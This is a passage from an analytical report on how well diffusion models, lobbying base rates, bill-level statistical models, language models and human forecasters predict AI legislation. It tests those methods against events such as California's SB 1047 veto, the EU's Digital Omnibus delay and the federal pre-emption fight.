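Inflation is a single national figure for each year, so the 266 state-years contain only six different values of it. Anything else that changed nationally from year to year could account for the inflation coefficient. Inflation also can't help the researcher choose a state, since it is the same in all of them. Unemployment varies between states, but it was highest in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. A model whose only general term for time is a straight line can't separate the effect of unemployment from the effect of shortened sessions.

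The year coefficient is the biggest problem. At 2.94, it multiplies the odds of adoption by about 19 every year. If a state has only a 1% chance of passing its first AI law in 2022 and everything else stays constant, its chance is 16% in 2023, 78% in 2024 and 99% in 2025. If inflation also falls by two points in 2023, which is less than it actually fell, that year's chance is already 97%. Under the model, every state without an AI law soon becomes nearly certain to adopt one.

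A steep trend like this may describe 2018–2022 reasonably well, because AI went from obscure to familiar in those years. But the model doesn't include the reason for the trend, so it can't predict when the trend will flatten or which states will resist it.

### Later studies disagree

Three later studies use more recent data, but their findings about which variables matter differ from those of Parinandi and colleagues and, in part, from one another.

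*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), a Penn State study, uses a dyadic model, which compares states in pairs to see whether one moves towards the other's policy. Kim's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Georgia Tech, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, analyses the text of more than 600 bills and what helped them pass. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition.

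| Study | Outcome | Sample | More likely with | Less likely with | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | A state adopts an AI law | 266 state-years to 2022 | Later year, earlier bills; weakly, Democratic control and a larger economy | Unemployment, inflation | Not significant |
| *Regulating AI in State Governments* | A state adopts AI policy | Pairs of states | Economic capacity, professional institutions | None reported in its summary | No effect |
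| Kim | A bill becomes law | Over 600 bills, 2017–2025 | Sponsor aligned with legislature and governor, more co-sponsors, tech jobs, institutional capacity | Higher education, larger GDP, Republican vote share | Little text shared across states |
| Denford and colleagues | Bills pass, fail or stay pending | 386 bills to October 2025 | Strong business environment | Less skilled workforce; higher income and education go with more failures | Not examined |

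The studies disagree most about wealth. A bigger or richer economy is associated with more adoption in two of them and with less success in the other two, which must be partly because they measure different things. If California considers 100 AI bills and passes 10, while a small state considers 4 and passes 1, California has passed ten times as many laws, but each of its bills had a 10% chance of passing, compared with 25% in the small state. Studies of states will therefore find that size helps, studies of bills will find that it hurts, and both findings will be correct. The researcher has to decide whether she wants to know if a state will pass any AI law or if her own bill will pass. For someone with a single finding about caseworkers, the second question is probably the relevant one.

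The results for education are harder to reconcile. Denford and colleagues find that states with less skilled workforces tend not to pass AI bills, and suggest that these states lack the expertise to improve the bills. They also find that bills fail more often in highly educated states, which they attribute to more ambitious bills and more conflict among stakeholders. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could explain a bill's failure in almost any state. The study also has too few cases for its method, because its six conditions can combine in 64 ways and there are only 50 states.

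The studies agree more about geography, and none that looked for the influence of nearby states found it. Kim's evidence is the most direct because it compares the text of bills, and copied text is stronger evidence of influence than similar dates. When AI bills closely resembled each other, it was often because legislators had reintroduced a bill in their own state or filed near-duplicates in one session. Wording also became more similar across states, but bills rarely reused text from another state's earlier session.

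Denford and colleagues report one difference that could be useful. Of the 114 bills they class as "responsible governance", which mostly set up structures for overseeing AI in government, 44 (39%) had passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. The gap is large, and it concerns the kind of bill, which the researcher can choose. Many of the other bills were still pending, so the gap may have narrowed since.

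### Who legislated after 2022

The years since 2022 are a rough test of the earlier pattern. Parinandi and colleagues' data end in August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so no predictor in the model could have captured its effect on legislators.

Unemployment did badly in this test. The national rate rose from about 3.6% in 2023 to 4% in 2024, the year state AI bills more than tripled. Inflation did better because it fell while AI laws multiplied, but many other things also fell over that period.

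The advantage of Democratic control also looks weak. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private companies. Democrats introduced more than 75% of the bills, but Republicans had introduced nearly 41% of those that became law. If those figures cover the same set of bills, a Republican's bill was at least twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's. Utah, Texas and Montana all passed AI laws that year under full Republican control, which would have led a forecaster using the 2018–2022 model to rate them less likely to act. Kim's finding about sponsors fits the newer data better because it concerns whether a sponsor's party is in power, whichever party that is.

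The time trend was more accurate. In the version of the model that lets states adopt repeatedly, the odds of adoption grow about fivefold each year. Allowing for lower inflation and slightly higher unemployment, a state with a 1% chance in 2022 has about a 98% chance in 2025. The forecast of widespread action was broadly correct, since the National Conference of State Legislatures, whose database Parinandi and colleagues used, counted 38 states that adopted or enacted AI measures in 2025. But giving all fifty states a 98% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from giving each state 50%. To be useful, the forecast would have had to identify the twelve states that didn't act, and a trend that is the same in every state can't do that.

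Denford and colleagues plan to repeat their analysis after the 2026 sessions. The repeat would be a much better test than this one if they published probabilities for particular states or bills beforehand.

### The best case for diffusion models

AI laws may be too new, and the samples too small, to show how states influence one another. The record of many policies over many years is a better source. Berry and Berry wanted to include "leader states" that others follow, but had no reliable data on which states those were. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke found a way to infer them in *Persistent Policy Pathways* (conference paper 2014, journal article 2015).

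The researchers took the adoption dates of 187 policies and used an algorithm designed to trace how things spread through a hidden network. If Connecticut repeatedly adopts policies a year or two after New Jersey, the algorithm is likely to add a tie from New Jersey to Connecticut. It adds the ties that explain the most adoptions. For each year they used only earlier adoptions, so that a state's decision couldn't help to predict itself. The version that predicted best used 35 years of adoptions and 300 of the 2,450 possible ties, an average of six "sources" per state.

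In any year, only 10–20% of these ties joined bordering states. California and New York were leading sources, as expected, but so was Florida, which earlier rankings had placed twelfth or thirteenth for innovativeness. As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers published since 1981 for reports that a law was "modeled after" another state's. States described as models more often tended to have more ties in the network. The correlation was 0.70, or about 0.50 on a scale that reduces the weight of New York and California.

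They then took five existing diffusion models, including Berry and Berry's, and added the number of a state's sources that had already adopted the policy. In the lottery model, a state's average yearly chance of adopting was 1% if none of its sources had a lottery and 25% if seven did.

The models were tested out of sample by leaving out one state-year at a time, estimating the model on the rest, and predicting the missing case. These percentages are the shares of cases predicted correctly.

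| Policy | State-years | Neighbours only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 857 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Gambling on Native American land | 364 | 89 | 91 | 90 |
| Capital punishment | 227 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 807 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| 151 policies pooled | 62,290 | 93 | 93 | 94 |

The network improved four of the five models by one to three points. This is better evidence than any of the AI studies provides, but counting correct predictions is misleading here, as it was for AI bills. States adopted lotteries in only about 3% of state-years, so always predicting "no lottery" would be correct more often than any version of the lottery model.

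That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers turned each probability into a yes or no by a random draw. Someone who drew "yes" at random 3.1% of the time would be right in about 94% of cases (0.969² + 0.031²). The original lottery model did no better, and the version with sources did about two points better. The three-point gain for capital punishment is only about seven cases, which luck in the draws could produce. A Brier score would have avoided the random draws and given a clearer answer.

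Predicting one left-out case at a time is also easier than forecasting. When the model predicts whether a state adopted a lottery in 1972, it has already been fitted to data from 1973 to 1986, whereas someone choosing a state today has only past data. The algorithm also ignores the traits of the states, so two states that tend to want the same laws may look as if one follows the other. Desmarais and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their simulations produced such ties from shared traits alone.

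The network may still help the researcher make a conditional prediction. If she can get a caseworker rule adopted in a state that many others follow, other states are more likely to adopt it than if she starts in a state that nobody follows. In 2005–2009, the last years covered, the states with the most followers were California, Connecticut, New Jersey, Florida and Washington. The list is best used only to choose between two otherwise equal states, partly because it is old and partly because Kim found little copying between states in AI bills. A fair test would be to infer the network from policies adopted before 2023 and use it to forecast which states would pass AI laws in 2023–2025.

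### What counting adoptions leaves out

We might learn little even from an accurate forecast that a state will adopt an AI law, because the models count laws without regard to what they require. The AI measures that Parinandi and colleagues studied include a 2020 Utah law that set up a partnership between universities and companies, and Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Delaware told its agencies in 2019 to plan for jobs lost to AI, which is closer to structural risk than either. An adoption model records all three identically, as a 1. Parinandi and colleagues separated consumer protection bills from others when they analysed votes, but not in their adoption model.

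The content of laws also changes as their number rises. Gluck and colleagues found that legislators in 2025 moved from broad frameworks with duties such as impact assessments to narrower laws that mostly require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A rule on caseworker numbers is a substantive duty, though it falls on an agency rather than a company. A state could pass five disclosure laws, and so look active in the data, without becoming more likely to pass her caseworker rule. Ideas can also spread without counting as adoptions. No state passed a law like Colorado's broad 2024 AI Act in 2025, but Gluck and colleagues think its definitions influenced other states.

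The models also don't track what happens to a law after the governor signs it. Parinandi and colleagues score a bill's progress from 0 (no bill) to 4 (the governor's approval). Some of the 2025 laws are deliberately lenient. Utah, for example, gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a legal defence if they maintain a governance policy. An agency may also lack the staff to enforce a law, which is likely when the rule exists because the agency has been losing staff.

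Laws can also be weakened or repealed, but the standard event history model permanently drops a state from the analysis once it adopts. Colorado postponed the start of its 2024 law, but the model would still count it as an adopter. Forecasting repeal would require a separate model that measures time from each law's passage, and there are probably too few repealed AI laws to estimate one.

The federal government could make the state counts much less important. In 2025 Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws. If it passed a law overriding them, the chance of an effective state law would fall in all fifty states in the same year. The model could not predict that drop from differences between states in income or neighbours, and it would keep forecasting adoptions of laws that no longer had any effect.

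## Do base rates, statistical models and forecasters predict policy better?

The simplest forecast about a policy is that it will stay as it is. The best study of how often that forecast comes true is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. Its first author, Frank Baumgartner, is a founder of punctuated equilibrium theory.

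### How often the status quo survives

To avoid studying only famous victories, Baumgartner and his co-authors drew organisations at random from federally required lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The team then recorded what happened to each issue over four years.

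| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Someone who always predicted no change would have been right 69% of the time over two years and 59% over four. A forecaster who gave every issue the average chance of changing would have had a Brier score of 0.21 over two years and 0.24 over four. The four-year score is barely better than the 0.25 she would get by giving every issue a 50% chance. No change is therefore a good prediction for next year but a rather poor one for the rest of the decade, at least on issues that attract paid lobbying.

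Resources barely predicted who would win. The team grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into one of 214 "sides" and scored each side's resources on ten measures, including lobbying budgets, campaign donations and membership. The correlation between resources and success was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents. Only 19 of the 98 issues had one side with a large advantage. Defenders of the existing policy had that advantage on seven issues, and the policy survived on six of them. Challengers had it on the other twelve and got some change on five.

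The wealthy may also have won earlier policy fights, so that existing policy already suits them. That would help explain why other research reaches such a different conclusion. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the lobbying study with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that American policy follows the preferences of the affluent and of organised business much more than those of average citizens. Both findings can be true, because a group's wealth may shape existing policy without helping to predict whether it will change next year.

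The White House was a much better guide. The president's administration took an active side on 30 of the 98 issues.

| Position of the White House | Issues | Significant change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing for change | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Not active | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| Defending the status quo | 18 | 1 (6%) |

A forecaster who knew only these percentages would have scored 17% better than one who gave every issue the average chance of significant change. This overstates her skill because the percentages come from the same issues she is forecasting, and because presidents may prefer to take sides on issues where they expect to win. Still, she could usually find out the administration's position in advance, and twelve issues are enough to suggest that this position matters a lot.

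The same data help show how many large changes happen without a surge of attention, a question that punctuated equilibrium theory left open. The team found no statistically significant link between policy change and salience (how much attention the media and government paid to an issue). Of the 27 significant changes, 13 happened on issues of low or moderate salience. That is close to the half that John and Bevan found in Britain, although salience over a whole period isn't quite the same as a surge. A researcher who waits for headlines before approaching anyone could miss about half of her chances.

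The theory is better at predicting the size of changes. More than two-thirds of the issues that changed within four years changed significantly, as one would expect from friction. The researcher can use that proportion even if she doesn't believe in friction.

### Forecasting bills

A base rate gives every issue of the same kind the same probability, whereas a statistical model can try to separate likely bills from unlikely ones. Nay (2017), in *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, did this for all 68,863 bills introduced in Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which about 4% became law. He forecast each two-year Congress using only data from earlier ones. The studies of state AI laws don't include a test like this.

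His model used the wording of each bill and its context, such as the sponsor's party, years in Congress and committee rank, the number of cosponsors and the subject. The baseline was the share of bills from the same chamber that had passed in earlier Congresses. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast based on | Bill as introduced | Latest version of bill |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.035 | 0.035 |
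| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

The full model beat the base rate by about 17% using information available at introduction, and by 40% using the latest version of each bill. The second figure overstates the model's ability to predict. Congress never revised 87% of the bills, because they went no further, so a revised text is a sign that a bill has already made progress. The model was better at ranking bills than these modest gains suggest, and ranking is more useful to someone choosing which of two bills to support. Using only information available at introduction, it gave a bill that passed a higher probability than one that failed about 85% of the time.

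When a bill was introduced, its text and the size of the sponsor's party in the chamber had similarly strong effects on its chances, and bills from long-serving sponsors also did better. Bills on tax and foreign trade did worst, but some tax bills count as failures only because Congress folds them into other bills.

Forecasts for a bill can mislead when its text changes. Nay's model gave the bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, a 23% chance at introduction, nearly five times the base rate. But the bill was then a few pages about housing tax changes for members of the armed forces, and the Senate later replaced its text with the health law. The 23% was therefore an estimate for a small housing bill, not for health reform. A proposal like the caseworker rule could also pass as a clause in somebody else's budget bill, and a forecast about her own bill would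 miss it.

State legislatures differ widely in the share of bills they take up. In *How Predictable is Your State?*, Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018) collected more than a million state bills and tried to predict which would reach the floor, meaning a vote or debate by a full chamber. On average 41% did, but the share was below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. A high share alone isn't a good reason for the researcher to pick a state, because some of the difference comes from how many bills legislators file. Colorado normally limits each legislator to five a year, so members probably drop their weaker ideas before filing.

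The models that used information on sponsors, committees and wording were on average 18% more accurate than guessing each state's usual outcome. But Eidelman and colleagues tested them on randomly held-out bills, so a model had usually been trained on other bills from the same session, and forecasting next year's session would be harder.

Most of the models are better at identifying failure than success. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) reports a score of 0.86 out of 1 for identifying bills that failed and 0.41 for those that passed. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found it harder to predict success for challengers than for defenders of the status quo.

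### Language models as forecasters

Newer work uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to make the forecast. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI policy, using a collection of 1,233 laws, bills and other measures from many countries. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that a forecaster gets right, so blind guessing scores 0.5.

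| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only, without a language model | 0.86 |
| Bill summary | 0.80 |
| Bill summary and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Title only, on 329 US bills | 0.51–0.55 |

The language model that read the bill did worse than a rule based only on which government was considering it. Congress passes almost none of its AI bills, while many of the foreign measures in the collection were adopted, so knowing the government is enough to predict most outcomes. When the model also had information about earlier events, it did slightly better than the rule. Given only the titles of American bills, it did little better than guessing.

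Even the higher scores may be inflated. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries give away the outcome for most US bills. Their main model, a version of GPT-3.5, supposedly learned nothing after September 2021, but it correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 onwards. *Large Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt telling the model to use only information available when a bill was introduced, but there is no guarantee that a model can comply.

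A clean test has to use forecasts made before the outcomes are known. Le and colleagues have saved 68 forecasts to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. But only 14 (2.5%) of the 558 AI bills introduced in Congress since 2015 have become law so far. If the 68 measures are typical, one or two will pass, and a model that predicts failure every time will look very accurate. State bills would make a better test, since about 16% of those on AI pass. GPT-3.5 is also old, and a current model might forecast better, although its training data would also include more of the past outcomes.

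### Human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 political experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls this work, published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting. As a group, the experts did worse than simple rules that extended the status quo or the recent trend. Experts who explained events through one big idea generally did worse than those who drew on many, and knowing more about a subject sometimes made the single-idea experts less accurate.

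Tetlock's finding is a reason to be cautious about forecasting with a single policy theory, but it isn't proof that doing so works badly. He didn't assign anyone a way of thinking, so people attracted to one big idea may be overconfident for other reasons. He also measured a style of reasoning, not the value of any particular theory.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led a team in tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a given date. The team called the most accurate 2% or so "superforecasters". Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), accurate forecasters also tended to know more about politics, be more open-minded and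 update their forecasts more often.

These results come from questions about world events, with horizons of months. They make it likely that a good forecaster could estimate a bill's chances better than the average lobbyist, but they don't test this comparison. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus host questions on AI laws, with public outcomes. Nobody seems to have published scores for those questions as a group, with a base rate for comparison, so it isn't known how well forecasters predict AI legislation.

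Language models are catching up with people at forecasting general questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared them on 464 Metaculus questions and concluded that the best models might match the site's average forecaster, though not its top ones. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

### Do the theories add anything?

Many of the features that helped these models are familiar from policy theory. Committees matter in punctuated equilibrium theory because they control which issues Congress takes up, and the coalition framework has always treated who holds power as important. But Nay didn't need either theory to find his variables. He started with a list from an earlier computing paper on which bills survive committee, and estimated from the data how much each variable counted.

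The gain from adding earlier events in Le and colleagues' test, from 0.80 to 0.89, is large. It also looks more promising, since Kingdon's theory is partly about events that make a problem urgent. However, people usually write about the events behind a bill because the bill became important. Le and colleagues excluded sources from after the outcome, but a bill with a well-documented history may still be one that was always likely to pass. A forecaster working in real time would have to judge which recent scandals will matter.

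They also tested whether models could predict how organisations respond to a bill, which is close to what the coalition framework is meant to explain. A description of what an organisation wants and fears helped two models predict whether a bill would benefit or harm it, but made a third much worse. Adding examples of how earlier bills had affected similar organisations gave more reliable results. Predicting an organisation's actual response, such as lobbying or suing, remained very hard. The best score was 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for assuming that everyone complies. For a researcher, what a group did about the last few bills is probably a better starting point than its mission statement.

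No published study seems to have tested policy process theories directly by comparing forecasters who used one with similar forecasters who didn't. The closest is *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), an experiment that randomly assigned volunteers in the intelligence tournaments to a training course of less than an hour or to no training. The course improved Brier scores by 6–11%. It covered base rates and common biases, but it also taught people to identify the powerful players and learn how their institutions work, which is a very simple theory of politics. Chang and colleagues couldn't say which parts helped.

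Someone could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. Half the forecasters would spend an hour studying base rates, and the other half would spend an hour studying both base rates and policy theory. At the start of a legislative session, both groups would estimate the chances of passage for several hundred state AI bills. With about 16% of bills passing, that sample should be enough to detect a fairly large difference in accuracy between the groups, but not a small one.

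Research on public opinion suggests a way to test a theory without volunteers. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* used a theory about which moral arguments persuade people to forecast opinion on 102 issues. The preregistered plan was to compare the forecasts with a simple benchmark and with historical trends once new survey data came out. A policy theorist could do the same by publishing a list of states where they think a policy window is open.

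### Before there is a bill

These methods work only on cases that can be counted. Nay's model applies to bills only after a member of Congress introduces them, and tournament questions need a clear event and a date. The lobbying study covers earlier stages, including obscure issues that never got a hearing, but only if they already had a lobbyist. Baumgartner and colleagues also warn that their method probably missed court cases and small regulatory matters. Of the venues the researcher is considering, she has good base rates only for the legislative committee.

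The forecast horizon is another limit. Tournament questions usually close within a year, and Tetlock has written that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance as their forecasts approached five years. In the lobbying study, the average chance of change and the effect of resources were both different after four years than after two. Lobbyists worked on almost two-thirds of the issues for at least six years, so a forecast for the coming session covers only part of a typical campaign.

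Suppose the researcher thinks she has a 30% chance of persuading a state legislator to introduce a caseworker bill, and that such a bill has the usual 16% chance of passing. Her chance of success is then about 5%. The 16% comes from hundreds of bills, but the 30% is a guess. Replacing that guess with a base rate would require a list of problems that researchers raised and legislators ignored, and nobody keeps one. Policy process theories have the least competition at this stage, and Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones all wrote about how problems get onto agendas. But nobody has scored the theories' forecasts at this stage either.

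## Would the theories have foreseen AI policy events since 2023?

Nobody seems to have published forecasts of AI policy made with these theories, so the nearest substitute is to take events whose outcomes are known and ask what each theory implied beforehand. Hindsight biases this test in the theories' favour, because anyone who knows that a governor vetoed a bill can easily find the parts of a theory that point to a veto.

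One partial remedy is to test each theory on claims its supporters had already made about other subjects. Punctuated equilibrium theorists claim that bodies in which many people must agree usually do nothing, that a surge of attention makes a large change possible, and that people who lose in one venue try another. Users of the coalition framework claim that allies stay together for a decade or so, and that a government won't reverse the core of its own programme while it holds power. Diffusion researchers claim that states follow certain leading states, though studies of AI laws found no sign that states follow their neighbours.

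The choice of events is unfair to the status quo baseline, because people remember these events for the change or the fight they involved. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's analysis cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A prediction that every bill would fail would have been right about 88% of the time, but hardly any of those failures would make a list of notable events.

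### California vetoes SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them for risky purposes. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified.

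Punctuated equilibrium theory fits the veto of SB 1047, but it would also have fitted a signature. Attention to AI had surged since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and both chambers had passed the bill, so a punctuation seemed to be under way. But a governor is a veto point, and friction stops most reforms. The coalition framework helps to list the two sides, with OpenAI against the bill and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies for it, but it gives no way to weigh them. Diffusion models would have predicted that California was nearly certain to pass some AI law in 2024. It passed 18, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, but that prediction would not have shown whether Newsom would sign SB 1047.

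The baseline depends on when the forecaster makes the prediction. Between 12% and 16% of state AI bills become law, depending on the year and the source, so SB 1047 looked likely to fail when it was introduced. Once it reached Newsom's desk, it looked likely to become law, because he vetoed only about 15% of the bills he received.

The coalition framework does better on what happened next. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on rules for advanced AI. They reported in June 2025, and he signed SB 53, a narrower bill centred on transparency, exactly a year after the veto. This is close to the framework's account of how rivals learn through a prestigious forum. Someone who knew that account could have advised the researcher in October 2024 to take her evidence to the academics. But nobody seems to have forecast this, and the framework expects rivals to learn when conflict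 is moderate, whereas the conflict over SB 1047 was arguably fiercer.

### Europe writes rules and then delays some

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023. Since August 2025, developers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

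ChatGPT drew enormous attention, and within about a year the EU made a large change that the status quo baseline missed. This is probably the best result for punctuated equilibrium theory, but the sequence only partly fits. In the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, France, which was chairing the member states' talks, proposed duties for general-purpose systems. As with nuclear power and pesticides, policy had begun to move before the famous trigger. In November 2023, with attention near its peak, France, Germany and Italy pushed to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. They failed, but a forecaster relying on attention would have had no reason to expect the attempt.

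France's change of position is also a problem for anyone who expects stable coalitions. A defender of that view could say that France was acting as a broker in 2022, as the chair of such talks usually does, and that by 2023 it had a young AI company, Mistral, to protect. That is a good explanation, but it depends on interests and on facts that came later.

The EU delayed most duties for high-risk AI systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay matters to the researcher because the delayed duties include human oversight, and the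 high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Both problems were visible well before 2026, and anyone who followed the standards bodies could have predicted trouble without a theory. The same law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the European Parliament added these bans during the negotiations, so the Omnibus was not simply a retreat.

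Punctuated equilibrium theory could explain either the delay or an on-time start. Under the theory, a new arrangement should outlast the attention that produced it, which suggests the duties would start on time, but resistance to change could equally explain why they didn't. A prediction of "no change" is also ambiguous, because it meant that the duties would start in August 2026 if the status quo is the law as written, but a delay if it is how companies were actually behaving.

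The coalition framework is clearer here. It implies that governments which had just passed the AI Act would adjust its details and leave its core alone. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and complains that the Omnibus mostly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo wanted deeper cuts and has no motive to understate the cuts that were made, so this is fairly good evidence that the core survived.

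Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 article, *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union*, tested three explanations of the EU's AI policy reform: global economic competition, the structure of the EU's institutions, and the preferences of domestic actors such as firms. She traced how decisions came about from 2017 onwards and checked how well each explanation matched the evidence. She concluded that all three shaped the reform and that together they explained its stages, from defining the problem to making the decision.

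These aren't the theories the researcher is asking about, though institutions overlap with friction, and domestic preferences overlap with coalitions. Justo-Hanani's account also didn't predict the rules for general-purpose models. It explains an incremental reform that had, at the time, led to a proposal without them. This is hardly a fault in an article written before ChatGPT, but it limits how useful the explanation is to a forecaster.

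The delay is a harder case. Global competition seems to explain it, since supporters of the Omnibus said it would protect Europe's competitiveness, but Justo-Hanani had used the same factor to help explain why the EU was regulating AI. If competition can push the EU towards or away from regulation, a forecaster needs to know when it does each, and a finding that all three factors matter doesn't help with that.

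### The fight over pre-emption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have pre-empted state AI rules, meaning that federal law would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the provision so that states would have to comply to receive federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it.

The baseline and the claim that Congress usually does nothing were both right, but the coalition framework was misleading about the allies. Someone who sorted people by their beliefs about regulating business would have put Republican governors on the same side as the White House and the technology companies. But the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* records that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the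 provision, along with groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, President Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors.

An analyst can make the framework fit by deciding that the governors' core belief was in the authority of states. That may be true, but before the vote the analyst would have had to guess which of two sincere beliefs the governors would put first.

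The margin was also a poor predictor of later policy. Cruz voted to remove the provision only after a compromise had collapsed and the provision was clearly going to lose. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees continuing pressure to centralise authority. Five months after the vote, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

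Venue shopping describes this well. Supporters of pre-emption had lost in Congress, so they turned to the president, the courts and then the Federal Trade Commission, which voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules could override state AI laws. A forecaster who knew punctuated equilibrium theory could have said in July 2025 that the fight would move to another venue, though not which one or when. The coalition framework also has some support. Shortly before the order, Leicht wrote in *The Night Before Preemption* that the unlikely mixture of groups opposed to SB 1047 had stuck together. That was little more than a year after the veto, so it is only weak evidence for a claim about stability over decades.

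The status quo baseline was wrong about the order but has been right so far about Congress, which has passed no pre-emption law. The proposals have also become weaker:

| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Block enforcement for ten years |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft | Override some state laws for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
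| November 2026 | Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Override only weaker state laws |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the draft's sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They also introduced the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not signed on to the November changes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

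### Illinois acts and Utah doesn't

Illinois enacted SB 315, an AI safety law, in July 2026. Diffusion research should be most useful here, since it studies which state acts next. California, one of the states that others have tended to follow, had enacted SB 53 ten months earlier. The two states don't share a border, so the Illinois law also fits the finding that borders don't matter much for AI.

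Parinandi and colleagues' main model couldn't have made this forecast, though, because it drops a state after its first AI law, and Illinois passed one on AI in video interviews in 2019. Their version that allows repeat adoptions keeps Illinois in, but it also predicts that nearly every other state is almost certain to act.

Utah, by comparison, did not pass HB 286, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent and died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". Utah could have followed California as easily as Illinois did. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, belonged to the party that controlled the legislature and the governorship,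 which made bills more likely to pass in Kim's study. Democratic control, which had weak support as a predictor in Parinandi and colleagues' data, would have correctly ranked Illinois ahead of Utah, but Republican states had passed plenty of AI laws in 2025.

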